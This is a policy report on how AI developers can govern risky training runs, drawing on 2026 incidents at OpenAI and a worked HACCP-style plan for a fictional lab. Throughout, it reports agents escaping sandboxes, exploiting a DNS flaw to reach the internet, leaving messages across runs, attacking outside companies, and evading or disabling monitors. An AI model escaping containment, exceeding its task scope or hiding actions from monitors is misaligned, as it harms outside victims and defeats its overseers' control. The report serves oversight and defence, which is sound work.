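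OpenAI has since made more effort to find safety problems. In September, it began rolling out a new process for staff to report safety issues, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By late October, a review of its agents' past activity had led it to notify more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). That total suggests that the review was thorough, but also that many earlier events had never reached anyone who would act on them.

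### Three lines of responsibility

Banks and many other large companies divide responsibility for risk among operators, risk staff and internal auditors. The Institute of Internal Auditors promotes this as the "three lines" model. The last column of the table shows how an AI developer might apply it.

| Line | Duty | Example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Run the activity and own its risks | Researchers who run a hacking test |
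| Risk staff | Set limits and challenge the operators | Safety staff who require live monitoring |
| Internal audit | Check both groups and report to the board | Auditors who sample past tests to see whether the monitoring was on |

An auditor who knew nothing about how the model worked could have checked a few of OpenAI's hacking tests and found that its monitors were not running.

The model's record in banking is mixed. Many banks used it before the 2008 financial crisis, and in 2013 a British parliamentary commission concluded that it had given them a misplaced sense of security. Risk staff had lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money, and much of the work had become box-ticking.

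Status depends partly on who reports to whom, as the Columbia investigators found at NASA, where one manager was responsible for the shuttle's safety, schedule and cost. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* describes Amelia Glaese as OpenAI's vice president of research and safety. Combining those roles could create the same conflict, but it could also give her the power to hold up research directly. In August, she told reporters that people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until training runs met new requirements.

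### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. This form of training, which works by trial and error, prepares models for release. The company was also holding back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

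OpenAI had concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached the critical threshold for hacking ability. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, many projects involving Astra or hacking stayed on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard. The company described the changes as a wider tightening of standards, not solely a response to the Hugging Face attack.

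On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a mistake in the set-up of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. During the pause, it had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It claims to have found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but routes that are harder to exploit may remain.

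These decisions show that OpenAI's leaders can stop expensive work. But they made both decisions after problems had arisen, and neither shows that a safety officer could stop a run over managers' objections.

OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can halt a model's further output within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the computing infrastructure, so research teams do not each have to build their own shutdown. However, a fast shutdown helps little if people take two hours to act, as California alleges they did in September. If the state's account is right, either OpenAI's new 30-minute limit for severe alerts did not cover the September alert or staff did not follow it.

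### Competition

A developer loses less by pausing if its rivals pause too. When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, it argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

OpenAI raised a similar concern in November. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards, and complained that it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable ones. OpenAI's safeguards also use computing power when training continues. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of its new monitoring at about 20%. If monitoring and the work it monitors share a fixed supply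 of chips, monitoring takes about a sixth of that supply.

Better information about rivals would help only if developers prefer to be careful when others are. Suppose that being careful is worth 3 to a developer if its rival is careful and 0 if the rival races, while racing against a racing rival is worth 1. If racing against a careful rival is worth 2, a developer that thinks its rival will be careful with probability p should be careful when:

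3p > 2p + (1 − p), which means p > 0.5

Credible evidence about the rival, such as an audit, could then change the developer's decision. But if racing against a careful rival is worth 4, the developer does better by racing whatever it believes about the rival, because 4p + (1 − p) is always greater than 3p. It would need a legal penalty or some other deterrent to stop racing.

Both companies claim, in effect, that information would help them, and some of their conduct is consistent with that. In coverage of OpenAI's November proposal, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incidents. OpenAI also decided not to release its next Astra model because an agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks, according to a headline accompanying ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement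 with four firms*. Competition has therefore made companies reluctant to promise pauses but has not stopped them from taking short ones. None of these training delays lasted longer than six weeks, so they do not show what a company would do if a pause meant losing its lead.

### Agreeing on a common standard

An industry body could help developers coordinate, but its members would need a common measure of progress. In late November, OpenAI proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. To cross the first limit, a developer would have to show that it could reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI suggested setting the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

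perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ]

N is the number of pieces of text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to piece i before seeing it. A model that gives every correct piece a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better model that gives each correct piece a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2.

The measure has weaknesses. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while making its models much more capable in practice. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published about its own models.

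The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments would play. American canners also asked for common rules in 1971, but those rules bound every company only after the FDA adopted them.

### Secrecy and outside reviewers

Secrecy makes any such agreement hard to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) observes that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information. When a developer shares more, it usually does so under a private contract and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

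Regulators have trouble too. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports California's complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson called the company's effort to understand the incidents "extensive and transparent" and pointed to its technical report and the independent report it commissioned.

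Some secrecy is justified, since a published weakness can help attackers. Brundage and colleagues would therefore have independent auditors examine confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. They propose four levels of assurance:

| Level | What auditors can do | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company tells them | The best current practice |
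| 2 | See more confidential information and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for leading developers |
| 3 | Take less for granted and examine more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

They also want auditors to disclose their financial ties and work under standard terms, so that companies cannot simply choose a lenient one. People would have to wait before moving between auditing and jobs in the industry. These sensible precautions come largely from financial auditing. However, the co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out such assessments and could gain if they were used more widely.

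On 16 November, the day California sued it, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that their access may include source code, training data, unfinished models and conversations with researchers. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment (whether models behave as intended) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, so its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

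In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the September pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators with the same access as employees. Under Apollo's terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, far longer than the six days that METR and Redwood's investigators spent there after the July attack. OpenAI can ask them to remove information because it is confidential, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. They can publish what employees tell them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently, though they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

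Some evidence suggests that outside reviewers find faults a developer has missed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

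Outside firms can also bring in new risks. According to another ITPro headline, "misconfigurations" by one testing company, Irregular, were behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If several developers rely on the same contractor, one mistake by that contractor can affect them all, which is known as a common-cause failure.

### Methods and rules that have to keep changing

Auditors also have to keep up with changes to the models. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because developers change their models and the software around them. They suggest that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Automated checks would cover the parts that change quickly, while auditors would periodically review slower-changing matters such as governance.

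OpenAI faces a similar problem with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear companies prepare them before operating something dangerous. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It treats full safety cases as a long-term aim, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to predict. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that the process slows its releases but said it has more confidence in them as a result.

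Speed does not always block adoption. OpenAI tested and repaired its containment in 11 days in September, partly because it could use agents to search for flaws. That is much faster than most engineering reviews, although a quick search may miss slow or unusual attacks.

A developer can also respond to a fast-moving model by changing its own rules. Much of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from 2023, and the company was rewriting it in August as Astra approached one of the framework's thresholds. Anthropic had narrowed its protection against insiders just before releasing Claude Opus 4. These changes raise the same concern as the "normalization of deviance" at NASA, where officials adjusted the standard to fit the hardware.

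However, revising a policy does not always weaken it. OpenAI says it is applying tougher safeguards, and a company writing its policy in 2023 could hardly have anticipated hundreds of agents working together. A company is most likely to weaken a rule when it already knows that a valuable model will break it, so the timing of a change and the independence of the people who approve it matter more than the number of revisions.

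California's SB 53 partly addresses this. Large developers must follow their published frameworks. If they materially change one, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company that violates its own framework, but it does not decide how demanding the framework should be.

### What the law requires of management

SB 53 also requires large developers to describe their internal governance and their use of outside assessors, but lets them choose the structure. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can use to show compliance with its AI Act. Under the code, signatories should assign clear responsibility for owning, monitoring and overseeing the most serious risks.

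In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary. OpenAI has linked its agreements with the four evaluators to it.

| Design choice | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Named owner for each risk | Voluntary, and in the EU code | Required at NASA, but little tested at AI developers |
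| Three lines | Voluntary, with similar duties in the EU code | Common in banking, with a mixed record |
| Authority to stop work | Mostly company policy | OpenAI used it twice, after problems had appeared |
| Board oversight | Voluntary under the White House accord | Weak |
| External audits | Part of an Illinois law due to take effect in 2027, otherwise mostly voluntary | Outside reviewers found weaknesses at OpenAI |
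| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | OpenAI's first agreements date from November 2026 |
| Industry bodies | Voluntary | Developers have not agreed on a common measure |

Board oversight has a weak record at OpenAI. Since 2024, its board has had a safety and security committee that can delay a release. That power helped little in July, because most of the activity came from a model OpenAI did not intend to release. Directors may also be unable to use their authority. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days after most of the staff threatened to leave.

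### How much to import

Ziosi and colleagues warn that emerging practices in AI safety often conflict with established risk management and may even undermine it. If developers choose which parts to adopt, they may leave out the inconvenient ones, such as a risk limit that they cannot change later. Similarly, the veterans' hospitals copied aviation's reporting system without its waiver of penalties. Such omissions are easier to spot when developers set out to adopt an established system whole, and experienced auditors already know how to check such a system.

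Supporters of lighter methods reply that established systems rely on a product staying much the same during assessment. If a full safety case takes a year and a developer changes its model every few months, the document will describe a model no longer in use. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to set safety and security requirements now, starting with safeguards that people already agree on, and to strengthen them as they learn. OpenAI has an interest in rules that start light, but HACCP also developed in stages and protected food before it was complete.

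The two sides may want different things because they are thinking of different failures. In July, OpenAI left its monitors off, let separate runs share a server and did not escalate an alert. Other industries know how to deal with such faults, and their solutions still apply when a new model arrives every few months. Established methods help much less in judging whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. A developer that used the format of an aviation safety case for that question would still lack the evidence to fill it in. If the document looked complete anyway, it could falsely reassure the developer's managers, as the pandemic risk register did Welsh officials.

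## What would an AI security plan built from these methods contain?

HACCP, the food-safety method, requires staff to keep checking that controls work, so it suits faults such as a monitor that nobody switched on. The plan below applies its seven principles to a fictional AI developer called Tern. The plan is an untested illustration, not an established standard.

Tern wants to find out how well its new model can hack. For ten days, 400 agents will try to break into copies of ordinary business software, each agent in its own sandbox. Tern will switch off the model's refusals to see everything it can do. The agents need programming tools, so every sandbox can reach one internal package server, which holds copies of public software.

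| Principle | Tern's entry |
|---|---|
| Analyse the hazards | An agent attacks another company over the internet, separate agents work together, or an agent finds credentials that lead to the model's weights |
| Identify the critical control points | The network gateway, the package server and the system that issues credentials |
| Set critical limits | No connections to unapproved addresses, no messages between runs, and no credentials that work outside their sandbox |
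| Monitor | Software checks all three limits every minute, and staff read 50 random transcripts every four hours |
| Take corrective action | A breach stops all 400 agents automatically. For any other serious alert, the duty officer, Ana Reis, stops the run within 15 minutes unless she can show that the alert is false. After a real breach, Tern restarts only when it has found the cause, repaired it and spent 48 hours looking for other ways out |
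| Verify | A separate team stages 60 escapes before the run, and an outside auditor compares the gateway's log with the cloud provider's |
| Keep records | Storage that nobody can edit holds every alert, decision and reason, and the number of hours the agents ran |

The closest official guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices cover preparing for, detecting, responding to, recovering from and reporting incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. "Super intelligence" here means AI. A recent executive order directs federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

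### Control points and limits

A control point has to be a step where staff can stop a hazard and measure whether the control is working. Training the model to behave well may reduce the danger more than any firewall, but staff can't measure its effect during a run. Tern therefore treats it as groundwork, as a food company treats cleaning, rather than as a control point.

The package server is easy to overlook because it is there for convenience. Agents that can write to it can leave notes for one another, as OpenAI's agents did, so Tern makes it read-only. The federal practices also recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A separate server for each run would cost more, but runs would share less infrastructure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) goes further, concluding that the company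 should train its frontier models with no live internet access.

Tern cannot base its limits on laboratory measurements, as a juice producer can. It can easily check for "no connections", but an empty log shows that the agents stayed inside only if the log would have recorded an escape. The 60 staged escapes test this. If the monitor misses a fraction m of escapes, the chance that it catches all 60 is:

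(1 − m)⁶⁰

This falls to 5% when m is about 4.9%. A perfect score would therefore let Tern be 95% confident only that the monitor misses fewer than about one in 20 escapes of the kind Tern staged. To be equally confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, Tern would need to stage about 300 escapes and the monitor would have to catch them all.

The team can stage only the escapes it has thought of. Tern's own agents might find others, but letting them search carries the same hazard as the evaluation. The federal practices advise using AI for such attacks only where its out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

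### Stopping and restarting the run

If each of Tern's agents takes one action every ten seconds, together they take 2,400 actions a minute, or 144,000 an hour. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted "tens of thousands of automated actions" in the whole July attack, so an hour may be too long to wait.

OpenAI's rules could allow about that long. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for issuing an alert after monitoring picks up worrying activity. Staff may then take up to 30 minutes more to check a severe alert before pausing the run. Tern avoids both delays when an agent breaches one of its three limits, because software can recognise the breach and stop the run. OpenAI has since automated its response to a similar case, stopping the work if monitoring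 detects that a model in training has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

Other warnings require human judgment. A transcript might show an agent wondering how the scorer works, which could be harmless curiosity or the start of an attack. Reis decides which it is, and if she is still unsure after 15 minutes, she stops the run. She does not report to the research team, and nobody on it can overrule her. Tern also stops the run if a monitor goes silent, because an agent could otherwise disable the monitor to gain time. The federal practices also include shutdown policies that cover monitor outages and tampering.

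Before restarting, Tern saves the evidence and tests its monitors, logs, network rules and shutdown switch, as the agencies recommend. The head of security, Omar Haddad, then decides whether the run can continue. Tern adds the 48-hour search because closing the known routes was not enough for OpenAI in July.

### What HACCP leaves out

HACCP teams usually work through hazards one at a time, so they can miss a common cause that defeats several safeguards. Tern looks for such causes by listing what each safeguard depends on.

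| Safeguard | Cloud account | Administrator password | Staff who maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A | Same | Network team |
| Monitor | A | Same | Safety team |
| Shutdown switch | B | Same | Network team |

If each safeguard independently failed in one escape out of 100, all three would fail together in one escape out of a million. But if an agent has a 1 in 200 chance of finding the password they share, the chance of all three failing is at least 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times higher. Tern should use a separate password for each safeguard and keep the passwords on systems the agents cannot reach.

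A plan can also go out of date. Tern's approval covers one version of the model, one set of tools and 400 agents, and it lapses after 14 days or when any of these changes. Similarly, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models and only some risks from internal ones. Most of July's activity came from an internal model, so Tern's rule has to cover internal models too.

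Tern also needs to hear about near misses. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the federal practices define a near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A separate category is useful because companies may otherwise not report anything short of a security breach. In spring 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI knew but did not disclose it, and later explained that it had not been a security incident, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

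OpenAI introduced a disclosure framework in September. Its researchers report misbehaviour to senior safety and alignment leaders, who decide whether to investigate further, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This may work well for staff who trust those leaders. Tern lets staff report instead to a reviewer outside the research and safety teams. The reviewer removes their names from the report, can still call them with questions, and tells them within ten days what happened to it. The reviewer can also send near misses to NIST and the NSA, which accept them voluntarily. NIST is not a regulator, so it could play the part NASA plays in aviation, but it cannot waive penalties under state law.

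Finally, Tern needs an emergency plan with contacts outside the company:

- The cloud provider, which can cut off the agents if Tern's own shutdown fails.
- Security staff at companies the agents might attack, including hosts of code and AI models.
- Federal and state agencies, with the deadline for each legally required report.
- An outside team of investigators, under contract before the run begins.

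Reis calls a possible victim within an hour, even if Tern is not yet sure that its agents are responsible. She uses telephones because an agent might be able to read the company's chat system. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the federal practices leave victims exposed. He co-founded a security company, so he has an interest in the subject. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but a victim still depends on the developer to realise what has happened and call.

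Responders also need to know which tools they can use. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) describes a Chinese open-source model as providing a defensive solution in the July incident. A company that does not want to rely on such a model should test an alternative before an emergency.

### Emergency exercises

Some emergencies would be too large for one developer to manage. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) examined how the US government would handle three: an AI system escapes human control, a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights, and users bypass a public model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. For each, they wrote a plausible scenario, asked how officials could detect and respond to the threat, and looked for gaps.

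In Wasil and colleagues' loss-of-control story, some employees are worried but do not know whom in government to tell. Wasil and colleagues therefore recommend a hotline staffed by people who understand AI, regular government interviews with developers' employees, and auditors based inside the companies, like the resident inspectors at nuclear plants. They also want officials to consider in advance which events would trigger an emergency response, and to rehearse that response.

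Their story assumes an AI that speeds up AI research tenfold and is good at winning over its developer's staff. The July attack required neither and may have been a better subject for a first exercise, since most of the decisions were about ordinary matters such as who could stop a test.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, November 2025) recommends regular tabletop exercises that bring together government, companies and non-profit groups. It also recommends having AI companies help update CISA's incident response playbooks and creating a permanent process for reviewing incidents and learning from them. The federal practices of October 2026, which are voluntary, have since recommended drills for developers.

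In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson (2026) argues that countries and companies should prepare for failure, even though doing so can seem like giving up on prevention. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that some accidents are inevitable in systems with complicated interactions and little slack, however good their safety devices. AI agents act quickly and often work inside such systems. Jackson concludes that those who recover well may gain more from AI over time than those who adopt it first. However, a developer could misuse this argument to excuse accidents that Perrow would not have considered inevitable, such as one that happened because nobody switched on a monitor.

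Tern runs its exercise on a Saturday night without warning the staff on duty. The staff receive a vague alert that agents seem to be leaving messages on a server. The organisers time how long the staff take to stop a real but harmless run, then have them call every number on the emergency list. A tabletop discussion would be cheaper, but it might not reveal that a phone number is wrong or that the duty officer's account cannot stop the run.

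### Safety cases for AI training

Someone also has to judge whether these controls are enough. One way is to write a safety case, the kind of structured argument OpenAI proposed in September for frontier reinforcement-learning runs.

Tern's case might claim that its evaluation is very unlikely to harm anyone outside the company. The argument would have three steps: agents will rarely escape, the run will stop within a minute if they do, and they can do little harm in a minute. The staged escapes support the first step and timed shutdown tests support the second. Tern has no evidence for the third, and its agents could take 2,400 actions in that minute. This gap is easier to see in a written argument than in a list of safeguards.

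*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜 in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's process in detail. After the safety case is complete, another team member writes a dissent report that looks for flaws and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company starts a plan to pause every affected run.

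The vetoes give OpenAI several chances to catch a mistake. If three reviewers each had a 50% chance of stopping a dangerous run and judged independently, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. But they work for the same company, read the same documents and face the same deadlines, so the real chance is probably lower. Auditors would have enough access to check the case, but the guidelines give the vetoes to OpenAI's own leaders.

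Test results are weaker evidence for a safety case if the model recognises the tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI wants developers to track how often models recognise tests and set levels at which they would block a run. OpenAI also recommends that automated graders not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to hide its intentions from monitors.

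The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the internal or external deployment of finished models. The July attack happened during an evaluation, so a rule that applied only before training might not have stopped it. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by its staff, and another before public release.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubts the proposal would be enough but thinks carrying it out in full would be a great improvement. He also reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could turn one company's guidelines into a common requirement if its members agree.

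### The plan and the July timeline

The table shows how a company following Tern's rules might have responded to OpenAI's warning signs.

| Date (2026) | Possible response under the plan | Why it might have failed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | The team that sees the agents' notes files a near-miss report, and other teams check their servers | The team may not think the notes are worth reporting |
| 27 June | The message board breaches a limit, so the run stops | Nobody may have thought to set that limit |
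| 5–7 July | Evaluations stay closed during a 48-hour search for other routes | The search may miss the route that agents found on 8 July |
| 8–13 July | The run stops when an agent reaches the internet | The agent's route may bypass the gateway |
| 16 July | Staff check their own logs after Hugging Face reports an automated intrusion | They may assume that someone else's agents were responsible |

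The plan would probably have made the most difference on 27 June. Under Tern's rules, any message between runs would have been enough reason to stop, so staff would not have had to judge how dangerous the message board was.

A near-miss report may have been possible even earlier. In April, OpenAI gave a group of agents a task they were supposed to complete using only local files. They had trouble sharing files, so one agent uploaded them to the public internet and sent the others a link. OpenAI disclosed this in September. If staff noticed the upload at the time, a report could have warned other teams that agents would improvise ways to communicate.

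Hindsight makes the plan look better than it is. The plan limits messages between runs because OpenAI's agents are known to have sent them. A planner in May 2026 might have worried more about stolen weights and left the package server off the list. The timeline also leaves out the false alarms that staff had to handle. If a developer has 100 simultaneous runs and each produces a false halt every 50 days, staff will have to restart two runs a day. Within a few weeks, they may persuade their managers to relax the rule.

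Having a plan also does not mean that people will follow it. OpenAI already had an incident response plan in July. A fairer test would give people who do not know the history a mix of real warnings and harmless alerts, then count how many of each they stop.

### Measuring adoption

Tern measures the time from when the first sign of trouble appears in the logs to when staff make a decision, even if nobody notices the sign until weeks later. If Tern started counting at the alert, it would leave out every warning that the monitors missed. Tern reports the longest delay as well as the median, because if staff decided nine cases in ten minutes and the tenth took eight weeks, the median would still be ten minutes.

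Tern then calculates the share of halt orders that people obey within the time limit. If staff obey all ten halts in a year, Tern can be 95% confident only that they would obey at least 74% of such orders, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Unannounced exercises provide more cases, although people may obey more readily when they lose little by halting. Tern also uses each exercise to measure how many staged escapes the monitors catch and how many outside contacts answer.

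The number of near-miss reports is as hard to interpret as a count of disease cases, but Tern can use the same two-list method to estimate how many near misses occurred. If auditors find 20 near misses in the logs, staff report 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is about 30, and staff reported at most half of them.

An anonymous survey can help explain why the others went unreported by asking whether staff know about the reporting channel and, separately, whether they would feel safe using it to report their own mistake.

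Tern should be careful about attaching rewards to these measures. OpenAI's guidelines make senior leaders directly responsible for safety cases and incident response, and include safety in their performance reviews. This gives leaders a reason to prevent incidents, but also to describe them as less serious than they were. Tern could judge leaders on how quickly they respond to reports rather than on how few they receive.

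### Costs and a small trial

The monitoring cost in this table uses OpenAI's estimate of about 20%, though the real figure varies a lot between workloads. The other figures are invented.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, at 20% of $500,000 of computing | $100,000 |
| Duty officers, 240 hours at $150 | $36,000 |
| Outside auditor | $60,000 |
| Computers left idle by four false halts of six hours each | $50,000 |
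| Total | $246,000 |

The plan would add about half to the cost of the computing. Suppose it halves the chance of an incident that would cost Tern and its victims $50 million. It is then worthwhile if the chance of such an incident without the plan is above:

$246,000 ÷ (0.5 × $50 million) ≈ 1%

Nobody knows that chance or how much the plan would reduce it, so this calculation only shows what Tern has to believe to justify the expense. The delay may also hurt Tern more than the expense does if a rival is about to release a similar model.

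Tern can learn more from a small trial before it applies the plan everywhere. It starts by replaying old incidents to see whether its monitors would catch them. OpenAI did this with a small set of its own cases before it redeployed a model that could work on its own for long periods. The new monitoring caught considerably more of the model's unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low in severity. This result is encouraging, but a company can replay only the incidents it has found, and it may have designed the monitor with those incidents in mind.

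Next, Tern runs a real evaluation with 20 agents and an older, weaker model, and gives Reis full authority to stop it. This lets staff find out how often the limits cause false alarms while little is at stake. If that goes well and Tern has ten evaluation teams, it can draw lots to choose five that start using the plan three months before the others. All ten teams get the same staged alerts, and Tern compares how quickly the two groups stop their evaluations. Ten teams are too few to reveal a small improvement, but they could show whether the plan makes a large difference.

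Tern should decide before the trial what would count as failure, such as one ignored halt order or more than one false halt a day. By the end, managers will have spent money on the plan and may be reluctant to admit it does not work.
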